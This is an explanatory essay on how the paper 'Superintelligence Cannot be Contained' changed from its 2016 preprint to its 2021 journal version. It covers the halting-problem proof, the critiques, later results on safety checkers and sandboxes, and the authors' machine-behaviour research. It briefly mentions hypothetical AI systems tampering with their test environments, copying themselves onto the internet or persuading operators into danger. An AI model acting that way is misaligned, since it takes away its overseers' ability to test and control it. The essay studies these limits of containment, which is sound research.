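# How the paper "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" developed from its 2016 preprint to its 2021 publication

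## The containment problem and the proof in the 2016 preprint

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) is a short paper in which six computer scientists use a classic result about the limits of computation to argue that no program could reliably keep a superintelligent machine from harming people. Following the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, they define a superintelligence as a hypothetical agent far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 4 July 2016. His co-authors were Manuel Alfonseca of the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, Manuel Cebrian of Data61 (a unit of Australia's national science agency), Antonio Fernández Anta of the IMDEA Networks Institute in Madrid, Lorenzo Coviello of Google and Andrés Abeliuk of the University of Melbourne.

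The preprint is seven pages long, with five cartoons, and Rahwan filed it under "Computers and Society". The theorem and its proof take up only a few lines. Much of the rest covers the history of worry about superintelligence, earlier proposals for controlling it, and stories by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and W. W. Jacobs. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published a revised version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), in January 2021. It has the same theorem but uses "total containment" where the preprint uses "containment".

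### The control problem

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had appeared in 2014, and public statements by Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had drawn attention to its subject well outside academic philosophy. Alfonseca and colleagues also link the timing of the debate to a 2015 result in which a program learned to play classic arcade games at a human level, guided only by a reward signal. Other researchers were already working on containment as a practical problem. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), first posted that April, is about how to safely test an artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human ability in all areas. Such a machine might tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous.

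Bostrom uses the term "control problem" for the general problem of how people can make sure that a superintelligence they have built acts in their interests. He sorts the proposed solutions into two classes, which Alfonseca and colleagues set out in a table.

Capability control limits what the machine can do. Its builders might confine it physically or restrict its sensors and its communication with the outside. They might also make it depend on rewards that humans give, stunt it with poor hardware or data, or install tripwires that shut it down when it becomes too dangerous.

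Motivation selection shapes the machine's goals. The builders might write ethical rules into it directly, as in Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, or teach it to keep within modest limits. They might instead give it a procedure for finding better moral rules than they could write, or start with a system that is already benign, such as a human brain, and make it more intelligent.

Bostrom finds weaknesses in all of these. A machine told to maximise happiness might conclude that it is efficient to destroy life on Earth and run fast simulations of happy thoughts. A machine sealed in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, would be useless, and giving it even a narrow channel of communication could be risky.

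Alfonseca and colleagues then set these difficulties aside and assume the best case, in which people can write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. They ask whether anyone could then guarantee containment. They call a superintelligent machine *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that its program will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. In Bostrom's scheme, such a strategy is closest to a tripwire, except that a forecast of harm triggers it. The Faraday cage does not meet this definition, however safe it may be, because it blocks harmless actions as well as harmful ones.

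### Turing machines and undecidable questions

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" applies computability theory to the containment problem. This branch of mathematics studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do with unlimited time and memory. Its standard model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol on one square, and that symbol and its current state determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a simple example. In its first state, the machine writes one symbol, moves right and switches to its second state. In the second state, it writes a different symbol, moves right and switches back. Started on a blank tape,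 it alternates the two symbols forever.

Turing saw that one can write a machine's rules as a string of symbols and put that string on another machine's tape. He designed a single *universal* machine that reads such a string and follows the rules, so it can do whatever any Turing machine can do. An ordinary computer works similarly when it runs different programs. Most computer scientists also accept the Church-Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can compute. If they are right, a proof that no Turing machine can do some task applies to every computer anyone could build.

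The tasks here are yes-or-no questions about a range of inputs, such as "Is this number prime?" Such a question is *decidable* if some algorithm stops with the right answer for every input, and *undecidable* if no algorithm does.

The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Running the program can show that it stops, but can't show that it never will, because it might always stop at the next step. No method works in every case, including analysis of the program's text. To prove this, suppose some procedure always answered correctly. One could then build a program *q* that takes any program *p* as its input and uses the procedure to find out whether *p* stops when run on its own text. If the answer is yes, *q* goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, *q* stops. When *q* runs on its own text,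 it therefore stops exactly if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues credit the result to Turing and, independently, to the logician Alonzo Church. Most textbooks also credit Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024) show in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the history is more complicated. Turing's 1936 paper contains neither the phrase "halting problem" nor the argument just given, and his machines were meant to run forever. He did prove other problems undecidable, including whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which is easy to translate into the halting problem and back. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit, and the containment proof does not depend on who receives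 it.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from stopping to behaviour in general. The Open Logic Project's *Rice's Theorem*, a textbook section, distinguishes a program's text from the function the program computes. Many questions about the text are decidable, such as whether it has more than 22 lines or includes a "while" statement. Rice proved that every question about the function, such as whether the program ever outputs an even number or gives the same output for every input, is undecidable unless the answer is the same for all programs. The preprint's wording, that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, is too loose, since a machine's number of states is also one of its properties and can simply be counted. This error doesn't affect the main proof, which does not use Rice's theorem.

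### From halting to harming

Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two tasks, both defined in terms of the machine's program *R* and its input *D*, which they take to be the state of the world. The *harming problem* is to compute a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* will harm humans and FALSE if it will not. The *control problem*, in a narrower sense than Bostrom's, is to compute a function Control(*R*, *D*) that first calls Harm, then blocks the program if the result is TRUE and lets it run if FALSE.

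Control is at least as hard to compute as Harm, because anyone with a working Control could tell whether a program is harmful on a given input by checking whether Control blocks it. Proving that Harm cannot be computed therefore proves that Control cannot be either.

The method is reduction, the usual way of proving a new problem undecidable: show that a solution to the new problem would also solve an old one that is known to have no solution. The old problem here is halting, and the bridge between the two is a program the authors call HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine *T* and an input *I*, and has two instructions:

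1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans and takes a finite time.

If *T* stops on *I*, HaltHarm moves on to its second instruction and harms humans. If *T* never stops, HaltHarm stays on its first instruction forever and harms nobody, because a Turing machine working on its tape has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if *T* stops on *I*.

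Now suppose that somebody has written a Harm that works for every program and every input. It must then work when the program is HaltHarm and the input is the pair (*T*, *I*), which gives a chain of equivalences:

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = TRUE ⟺ HaltHarm harms humans on (*T*, *I*) ⟺ *T* stops on *I*.

One could determine whether any machine halts on any input by putting both into HaltHarm and calling Harm. This would solve the halting problem, which has no solution. So no such Harm exists, and the harming problem is undecidable (Theorem 1).

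The authors infer that a harm checker would have to simulate *R* in isolation, because the checker must not do harm itself. The proof does not depend on this inference, since it rules out every way of computing the answer, whether by simulation, by reading the code or by a method nobody has thought of.

Theorem 1 concerns programs in general, and HaltHarm is an artificial one. The theorem leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence belongs to a restricted class of programs for which harm is decidable. Programs without loops, for instance, always stop, so the halting problem is trivial for them. Assumption 2 is meant to exclude this possibility. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine's program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, that the state of the world includes every input such a machine could run on, and that the language of the program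 contains at least one operation HarmHumans(). They justify this by saying that both the program and the world are arbitrarily complex. They also cite Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, so a mind that surpasses the human one should be at least that. They conclude from the theorem and the assumption that the containment problem is incomputable (Corollary 3), arguing for this step in a few sentences without a separate formal proof.

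### Easy machines and a hard one

It helps to put actual machines into HaltHarm. Let *T* first be a machine whose only instruction is to stop. HaltHarm gets through its first line at once and goes on to the second, so people come to harm, and the right answer from Harm is TRUE. Next let *T* be the two-state machine that alternates its symbols forever. HaltHarm never gets past its first line, and the right answer is FALSE, even though the harmful routine sits there in the code. (A checker that merely searched the text for harmful instructions would get this one wrong.)

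Anybody can judge both cases by reading a few lines, and a programmer could easily write a checker that handles both, along with every loop-free machine and many others. Theorem 1 allows this, since it rules out only a single checker that is right about *all* programs and inputs. The journal version makes the same point about the halting problem in a terminology box, which says that for some programs, it is perfectly possible to predict that they will halt.

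Inspection can fail even on surprisingly small programs, though. The preprint illustrates this with a section on busy beavers, which are Turing machines that start on a blank tape, eventually stop, and leave as many marks as any machine with the same number of states can. The best five-state machine then known runs for 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 marks. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but in 2016 nobody had proved that they did. If *T* had been one of those 40 machines, whether HaltHarm would ever hurt anyone would have been an open problem in mathematics.

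A checker that simulates HaltHarm step by step, with the harmful routine disconnected, will eventually detect every case in which harm would occur. But simulation alone can never rule out harm, since a machine that has run for a billion steps may stop at the next one.

### What was already known

None of this would have surprised a specialist in computability. "This is a standard methodology in theoretical computer science," Alfonseca told Jordan Pearson of the online magazine Motherboard (2016), who reported on the preprint on 8 July, four days after Rahwan posted it. Rice's theorem already comes very close to Theorem 1. Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one that acts on the world as a function of its program's output. If harm depends only on that output, then "produces a harmful output on input *D*" is a property of what the program computes. Some programs have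 this property and some lack it, so it is undecidable directly by Rice's theorem. The construction is also similar, since the standard proof of Rice's theorem builds a program that runs one computation and, only if that one stops, goes on to behave like another. The paper gives "harm humans" as an example of a property to which Rice's theorem applies, but only after its own proof, while arguing that people might be unable to tell when a superintelligence had arrived.

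A closer precursor was a paper by Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Pearson mentioned that in 2014 a team had found it impossible to design an algorithm that correctly predicts whether another algorithm will act morally. He did not name the team, but according to an earlier article in the same magazine, Motherboard's *Does the Halting Problem Mean No Moral Robots*, it was a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

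Englert and colleagues worked with variants of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram. In the last variant, an engineer with a criminal past delivers the software for a railway switch, together with its full source code. A robot has to keep her in custody if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her if it could not. The right choice exists, and the robot has all the information needed to determine it. They proved that no algorithm can always find it, even if the engineer truthfully promises that her program runs quickly on every input.

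Their proof is built almost exactly like HaltHarm. For any program *B* and input *y*, they construct a new program that simulates *B* on *y* for as many steps as the new program's own input is long. If *B* stops within that time, the new program jumps to a marked instruction; otherwise it ends without reaching it. Some input therefore leads to the marked instruction if and only if *B* stops on *y*, so a checker that could always tell whether a program might reach a given line would solve the halting problem. The program in the preprint has no time limit, its marked line is HarmHumans(), and the question is about one input rather than all inputs. The Darmstadt theorem is somewhat stronger because it still holds for programs that are certain to finish quickly. The preprint's 34 references do not include it.

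The two groups drew different practical lessons. Englert and colleagues recommended that the makers of intelligent machines submit a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Undecidability does not rule this out, because particular programs can still be proved correct. Alfonseca and colleagues discussed the same techniques, known as formal verification, but argued that they work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. In their view, a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need the state of the world as input.

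The proof uses only the two-line program and the reduction, but Pearson's summary made it sound stranger by introducing a regress. He described an AI containing every program in existence, which a container would have to simulate although it already simulates everything else, "and so we arrive at a paradox". Pearson did tell his readers that the result was theoretical and did not guarantee anything about the future, and he raised the possibility of testing a machine until people could be reasonably sure how it would behave. Alfonseca was doubtful, and replied that nobody could realistically rule out harm to people from a superintelligent AI, supposing one could exist at all.

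## From "containment" to "total containment": what the journal version changed

Alfonseca and colleagues published the journal version in a special track on AI and society. They submitted it in June 2020, almost four years after Rahwan posted the preprint, and kept editing it until at least 7 August, the access date on four of its web references. They don't explain the gap or mention whether reviewers asked for changes. Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?*, a magazine report on the publication, doesn't explain the gap either. It describes the journal text only as an expanded version with more presentation details, references and comments about alternative scenarios.

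The mathematics hardly changed. Theorem 1, Assumption 2 and Corollary 3 keep their numbers and nearly all their wording. The main differences are in the text around them:

| | Preprint (2016) | Journal version (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle, according to the abstract | "such containment" | "total containment" |
| The simulations that strict containment would need | "infeasible" | "impossible" |
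| Best case imagined | People can write perfectly reliable control rules | People have perfectly confined the machine, and experts test it before release |
| Question about that case | Could anyone guarantee containment? | Could anyone verify that the machine is harmless? |
| Asimov's laws | Quoted in full | Discussed but not quoted |
| Cartoons | Five | Two |

### A narrower claim and a stronger word

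"Total" makes the claim narrower, but Alfonseca and colleagues never define it. They use "total containment" only in the abstract and one section heading, while the title and Corollary 3 still refer to containment without qualification. Their definition of a containable machine, which is the same in both versions, suggests the most natural reading, that total containment would mean blocking every harmful action and no others.

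The change from "infeasible" to "impossible" goes the other way, and I think it made the abstract less accurate.

A universal machine can simulate any program, but nobody can learn from the simulation, in every case, whether harm will follow. The abstract also applies the stronger word to both theory and practice, although a proof about machines with unlimited time and memory does not establish what is possible in practice.

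The new best case fits the theorem better than the old one because Harm tests a program rather than confining it. But it is an odd fit for the title, since the argument that a superintelligence cannot be contained now starts from one that people have contained perfectly. The old sentence about perfectly reliable control strategies still appears later, just before the definition of the harming problem.

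Alfonseca and colleagues also added references to earlier work on AI safety, including work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stuart Armstrong and Roman Yampolskiy, and the paper *The AGI Containment Problem*. They still did not cite the Darmstadt theorem of Englert and colleagues. They dropped a list of four institutes that study existential risk, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which published a critical reply soon after the paper came out.

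### Approximate answers

The largest concession is a new paragraph after Corollary 3. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. They compare it to the verification of source code, where researchers have made progress by accepting approximate solutions. In the best case, they write, people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. This is much weaker than the title suggests, because many people would call a machine contained if engineers really could push the error rate as low as they liked.

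The theorem does not prove this remark, though. It implies that a checker that always answers must be wrong about some program, but an error rate has to be measured over a set of programs, and the paper specifies none. The two works cited in support, by Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler (2005) and Calude and Dumitrescu (2018), are about the halting problem, as their titles show. Alfonseca and colleagues do not explain how results about halting would give an error rate for harm.

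In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) measured error rates on random programs for a gatekeeper that must decide whether a program will ever perform a forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs of 4 to 24 instructions. A simple checker watched each one for a fixed number of steps and approved it if it had not performed the operation by then. Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. With 8 steps, the checker missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. With 128 steps or more, it missed none at any of these lengths.

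Programs written to defeat a checker gave very different results. For each of eight checkers, Pérez-Acle built a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict. Only the checker that simulated its adversary for the whole time allowed judged it correctly. The error rate therefore depends heavily on who writes the programs, and random programs are a poor guide to a superintelligence that might know how its checker works.

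### What happened to the five-state machines

Alfonseca and colleagues added a similar concession about busy beavers, the record-setting Turing machines. They wrote that incomputability does not prevent anyone from settling which machines hold the record for a given number of states *n*, but means that the algorithm needed must become more complex without limit as *n* grows. Both versions report that the five-state case is unresolved.

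This is no longer true. On 2 July 2024 the online collaboration bbchallenge announced a complete solution of the five-state case in *BB(5) = 47,176,870*. The solution proves that no five-state machine beats the champion that both versions mention. Allen Brady, who published the four-state proof in 1983, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the proof works. Let *S*(*n*) be the largest number of steps that any *n*-state machine takes before stopping, among those that do stop. Anyone who knew *S*(*n*) could run an *n*-state machine for *S*(*n*) steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never stop. An algorithm that computed *S*(*n*) for every *n* would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. But for *n* = 5, the number of machines is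 finite. The collaboration reduced nearly 17 trillion of them to 181,385,789 that it had to examine, and wrote "deciders", programs that each determine whether the machines in a large family stop. Most deciders look for a set of configurations that the machine can never leave and that contains no stopping configuration. Coq, a proof assistant that checks every logical step, verified the result.

None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many to simulate one by one. If Skelet #1 is the machine *T* inside HaltHarm, the program from the containment proof, people can now be certain that HaltHarm will never harm anyone.

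So people settled every case of a given size without a general method. But the work quickly gets harder as the machines get larger. Some six-state machines already lead to problems that Blanchard and colleagues consider mathematically hard. A 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. A 748-state machine stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other, so unless they do, those axioms cannot prove that it runs forever. Ordinary mathematics therefore cannot settle some individual programs either.

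In both versions, Alfonseca and colleagues infer that a superintelligent machine would be even harder to inspect because it would have arbitrarily many states. That is plausible for arbitrary programs, but size alone does not make a program unpredictable. For example, a program without loops is predictable even if it is long.

### The press release

The public announcement left out most of these qualifications. It came from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, where Rahwan and Cebrian were by 2021. The version of the press release on a German science news service, *Computer Scientists* (2021), is dated 11 January. The version on the Max Planck Society's website, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, says the researchers had shown that "it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". The release omits the word "total" and the small error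 rate, but it does mention near the end that no *single* algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm.

Rahwan's explanation in the release is also hard to match with the proof. He said a containment algorithm might inadvertently halt its own operations, and nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. Theorem 1 does not involve an algorithm accidentally halting itself. The nearest real difficulty is that a checker that works by simulation may run forever on a harmless program, and the people using it cannot know that it will never finish.

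Others repeated the unqualified claim within two days, including Fernández Anta's institute, IMDEA Networks, in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and the trade magazine Technology Decisions, in *Can we control super-intelligent AI?* (2021). Alfonseca was more careful, writing to Synced that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all." He expected the same of machines with human-level intelligence, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances.

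### From "no general checker" to "cannot be contained"

Even with the word "total", the paper moves from a claim about prediction to a claim about control. An online commenter objected to this step in July 2016, soon after the preprint appeared. Suppose the only way to harm people is to press a red button. By the theorem, no general procedure can determine whether a computer that can press the button will ever do so. But people could still build a useful computer that has no access to the button, or one that destroys itself when it gets too close. The commenter granted that it may be impossible in practice to cut a machine off from every means of harm. The paper's introductory sections discuss such difficulties, but the proof does not use them.

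CSER wrote its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, dated 25 February 2021, because press summaries had presented the paper as proof that complex AI cannot be designed safely. CSER's main point is that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers can write a program so that its behaviour is easier to verify.

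Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine (Assumption 2) and by expressing doubts about formal verification. CSER replied that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing what they compute. CSER did not claim that advanced AI would be predictable in practice, and it considered the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk.

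A later result shows that CSER's distinction between particular and arbitrary programs is not quite enough. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes a single, fully specified AI agent that can ask a computer to run programs. Given an input *x*, the agent asks the computer to run a program *p* on *x*. If *p* finishes, the agent then asks it to run a dangerous program *q*. When *p* is a universal machine, no algorithm can tell for every *x* whether the agent will request *q*. The agent is a particular program, but it accepts arbitrary inputs and treats them as programs to run.

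But this agent is HaltHarm with access to tools, and its designer has told it to do something dangerous as soon as the first program stops. The ability to run any program makes a machine's harmfulness undecidable only if the harm depends on the results of those programs. Assumption 2 gives the machine this ability and a harmful operation in its language, but it does not establish that dependence. CSER's objection to Corollary 3 therefore still holds, although CSER's reply needs to cover the inputs as well as the program.

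Another option is to drop the requirement that the control strategy allow *every* harmless action. A checker could then reject whatever it cannot prove safe. Theorem 1 does not exclude such a checker, and Pérez-Acle works out when a useful one exists. The gatekeeper must admit some programs, must reject others, and may do either with the rest. It can do this and always reach a verdict exactly when some decidable set contains every program it must admit and none that it must reject. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, already works this way. It admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones.

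Admitting only programs that a rule certifies as safe reduces usefulness, because the rule also excludes some safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule that admits a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. Among very small machines, the rule admitted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states, but only 47.3% of the safe ones with five. Better rules would admit more, but no rulebook that excludes every unsafe program can admit every safe one. For any such rulebook, one can write a program that searches for its own certificate and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The rulebook can never certify this program, because a certified version would be unsafe. The program therefore never performs the operation, so the rulebook has excluded a safe program.

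### Machines that always halt

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the use of Rice's theorem to argue that people might be unable to recognise a superintelligence. The theorem covers what a program computes, but not how it does so. Fox suspects that intelligence depends partly on speed, since a chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly seem intelligent. If so, Rice's theorem does not apply, and whether intelligence is decidable remains open. Fox argues that containment may also depend on how a program runs, because a machine might leak a secret by writing it in memory and then erasing it, without outputting it. But Fox accepts that harm is undecidable as Alfonseca and colleagues define it.

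Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the undecidability result and propose building only systems that are guaranteed to halt. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each answer, so it always finishes. A second program, the judge, can then check the answer and replace it with a harmless default if it is unacceptable. An agent made by running the network in a loop may never halt, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter, or some other built-in mechanism, that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps.

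They published this work the following year under a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). In the 2024 text they say that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intended. Somebody still has to write the judge. Alignment is also decidable only if the inputs are limited. In their example the inputs have *L* bits, so one could in principle test all 2ᴸ of them. Without such a limit, the Darmstadt theorem applies, since it covers even programs that finish quickly on every input.

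Even with limits on time and memory, checking whether a program is safe can take a long time. Franco and Gershenson show that the safety of an agent with bounded resources is decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists expect that no fast method exists for such problems. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must, in the worst case, work for about as long as the program is allowed to run, so it would be no quicker than running the program in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and blocking the forbidden operation if it came up.

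All these results concern a system that doesn't change. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the argument to systems that modify themselves, where a certificate of safety for one version may not hold for the next. Whether a modification preserves safety is also undecidable in general, by Rice's theorem applied to the modifications themselves. Only a system whose behaviour no longer changes keeps its certificate automatically. On this account, practical methods such as boxing an AI or demanding a proof with each program all sacrifice the system's freedom to change in general ways, a limit on verification time, or the exactness of the guarantee.

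## Machine behaviour and the paper's place in Rahwan and Cebrian's research

The proposals discussed so far are all meant to establish what a program will do before anyone relies on it. Between the preprint and the journal version, Rahwan and Cebrian promoted a different approach, which they called machine behaviour. It involves observing AI systems and experimenting on them to find out what they do.

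### The case for watching machines

Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) defined the field in their *Nature* article *Machine behaviour* as the scientific study of how intelligent machines behave. They included even simple algorithms if people use them to make decisions.

They begin by pointing out that these systems are now studied mostly by the engineers who built them. Engineers tend to check that a system does its intended job, such as recognising faces or driving in bad weather. Such checks can miss important effects on other people. In a 2019 interview with Quanta Magazine, *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, Rahwan imagined that autonomous cars had eliminated 90% of fatal accidents, but that one manufacturer's cars killed far fewer passengers and twice as many pedestrians. Those cars could pass every performance test, and only someone who compared the accident records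 would notice the difference.

Examining an AI system's code often doesn't reveal how it will behave. Companies keep the code secret, so outsiders may see only inputs and outputs. Trained models are hard to interpret even for their makers, and a system may behave in new ways once it interacts with people and other machines. Rahwan and colleagues therefore want to use the methods of the behavioural sciences, especially randomised experiments and statistical studies of systems already in use.

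Rahwan and Cebrian take their questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a 1973 Nobel Prize for founding the study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen asked what mechanism produces a behaviour, how the individual acquires it, what function it serves and how it evolved. All four questions apply to a trading algorithm. Its mechanism may be a simple rule that triggers buying and selling. It may have acquired an odd short-term strategy by learning from the market's response to its own trades. If the strategy makes money, rivals copy it, so it becomes more common. Its evolutionary history includes the design traditions its programmers inherited, which made some algorithms easier to build than others. Machines can evolve much faster than animals, since one software update can change how millions of cars drive.

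Researchers can ask these questions at three scales. They can study a single machine, for example by testing whether a program that scores the risk of reoffending behaves unexpectedly on data unlike its training data. They can study machines interacting with one another, as trading algorithms do in a flash crash. They can also study people and machines together, which Rahwan and colleagues consider one of the hardest and most important areas.

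Rahwan told Quanta that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to attributing agency to machines, because it takes responsibility away from people who may be misbehaving. He answered that biologists study the behaviour of ants and single-celled organisms without crediting them with free will. He has sometimes used language open to Bryson's objection, as when he spoke of "the rise of machines with agency" in MIT Media Lab's *Studying the behavior of AI*, an announcement of the *Nature* article. In the article itself, Rahwan and colleagues are more careful. They compare a harmful machine to a dog that bites someone, where the owner is responsible but it is still useful to be able to predict the bite.

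### Two kinds of unpredictability

The containment paper relies on computability theory, which involves no observation. Theorem 1 is certain and covers all possible programs, with unlimited time and memory. Studies of machine behaviour examine particular systems under particular conditions, and their results are usually statistical.

Prediction is also difficult for different reasons in the two fields. The function Harm(*R*, *D*) receives the complete program and the complete state of the world, and the theorem is that even these are not always enough to determine whether the program will cause harm. People who study machine behaviour usually have neither. Rahwan told Quanta that the field covers any machine whose behaviour is "not completely derivable from its design", and one of his examples was a very simple program that reposts messages. Its code might be easy to read but does not show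 how people and other programs will react to it.

Harm also returns only TRUE or FALSE. It would return the same value for a car that will kill one pedestrian and a car that will kill ten, so even a working Harm could not compare manufacturers in the way Rahwan had in mind.

### From the Media Lab to Berlin

Rahwan led the Scalable Cooperation group at the MIT Media Lab. Its former website, *Reimagining human cooperation in the age of social media and artificial intelligence*, describes the group's subject as how new technology can help people organise themselves and solve large problems together. The description does not mention the control of dangerous machines.

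Rahwan dates the idea of machine behaviour to a conversation with Cebrian in Harvard Yard in October 2017, fifteen months after he posted the preprint. Cebrian, who was affiliated with Data61 in 2016, was by then Rahwan's colleague at the Media Lab. Rahwan had been wondering why his friend Iain Couzin, an expert on animal behaviour, was not studying online bots.

The following March, Epstein, Payne and colleagues (2018) argued in *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* that researchers were creating AI systems faster than anyone was studying them. Cebrian and Rahwan were among the nine authors. To estimate the gap, the team searched the abstracts of all 7,241 papers from NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, between 1987 and 2017. They counted a paper as introducing a model if its abstract contained terms such as "novel" or "we propose", and as studying existing models if it contained phrases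 such as "we examine" and none of the terms on the first list. The number of papers introducing models grew faster. The method tends to exaggerate the gap, because a paper that did both counted only as introducing a model, and social scientists who study algorithms would usually publish elsewhere. Epstein and colleagues call the result proxy evidence.

They proposed to close the gap with TuringBox, an online marketplace without money. Contributors would upload algorithms, or code that gives access to a company's system, in return for reputation and easy comparison with other systems. Examiners, including social scientists with little programming experience, would post tasks to test how the algorithms behave. A typical study would put a system in a controlled environment, vary its inputs and measure its responses. Latanya Sweeney had already run a similar study in 2013 by varying the names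 in Google searches. She found that racially associated names were more likely to bring up advertisements related to arrests.

Epstein and colleagues also suggested, in one sentence, that the marketplace could reduce the dangers of emerging superintelligences by providing a controlled environment for examining them. Their 2018 paper does not cite the preprint, in which Cebrian and Rahwan had argued less than two years earlier that nobody could guarantee that such a machine would stay contained. In the journal version, Alfonseca and colleagues added a best case in which experts test a confined machine before releasing it. This resembles the 2018 suggestion, but they don't cite that paper either.

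The *Nature* article followed in April 2019, with 23 authors from fields including robotics, economics and anthropology. It listed the Center for Humans and Machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin as Rahwan's second affiliation, and he moved there that summer. Cebrian had joined him by the time the journal version of "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" appeared in 2021. In the institute's *The challenges posed by the information revolution*, Rahwan says the center studies how technologies such as AI change society and how human behaviour in turn affects the development of AI. The Scalable Cooperation group is no longer active.

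### An experiment on cooperation

The journal version cites one experiment from this research, reported in *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018). Cebrian and Rahwan were again among the authors. The experiment tested whether an algorithm called S# could cooperate with people in games that the same two players repeat many times. S# has a set of "experts", each a complete strategy or learning method. It selects one, follows it for a fixed number of rounds and then selects again. It can also exchange messages with its partner. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because sending one doesn't reduce a player's payoff or commit anyone to anything.

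The preprint *Cooperating with Machines* (2017) reports that 66 volunteers in the main user study played three games with one another and with S#. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers allowed messages in only some conditions, and measured how often both players cooperated and how often people took their partner for a human. Across the three games, S# was as effective as the human players when it could use both its strategies and its messages.

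Alfonseca and colleagues describe this result wrongly. They list "two-player cooperation games", citing Crandall and colleagues, alongside chess, checkers, *Jeopardy!* and some kinds of poker as games in which machines can now "defeat the best human minds". But S# was meant to cooperate with people, and it did about as well as they did. Rahwan and colleagues correctly write in the *Nature* article that bots can cooperate with people at levels that rival cooperation between humans.

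### Does the containment paper belong to this programme?

Rahwan appears to regard "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" as machine behaviour research. He lists the journal version on the *Machine Behavior* page of his website, together with the *Nature* article and the TuringBox papers. The category is broad, however, and also includes a 2026 paper on how language models contaminate online research about human behaviour.

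The authors' careers provide another link. The MIT Media Lab's membership page for Scalable Cooperation names five of the six, all except Alfonseca, but gives no dates:

| Author | Affiliation in the preprint | Former role in the group | Affiliation in the journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca | Universidad Autónoma de Madrid | None listed | Universidad Autónoma de Madrid |
| Cebrian | Data61 | Research scientist | Max Planck Institute, Berlin |
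| Fernández Anta | IMDEA Networks | Visiting professor | IMDEA Networks |
| Coviello | Google | Postdoctoral associate | University of California San Diego |
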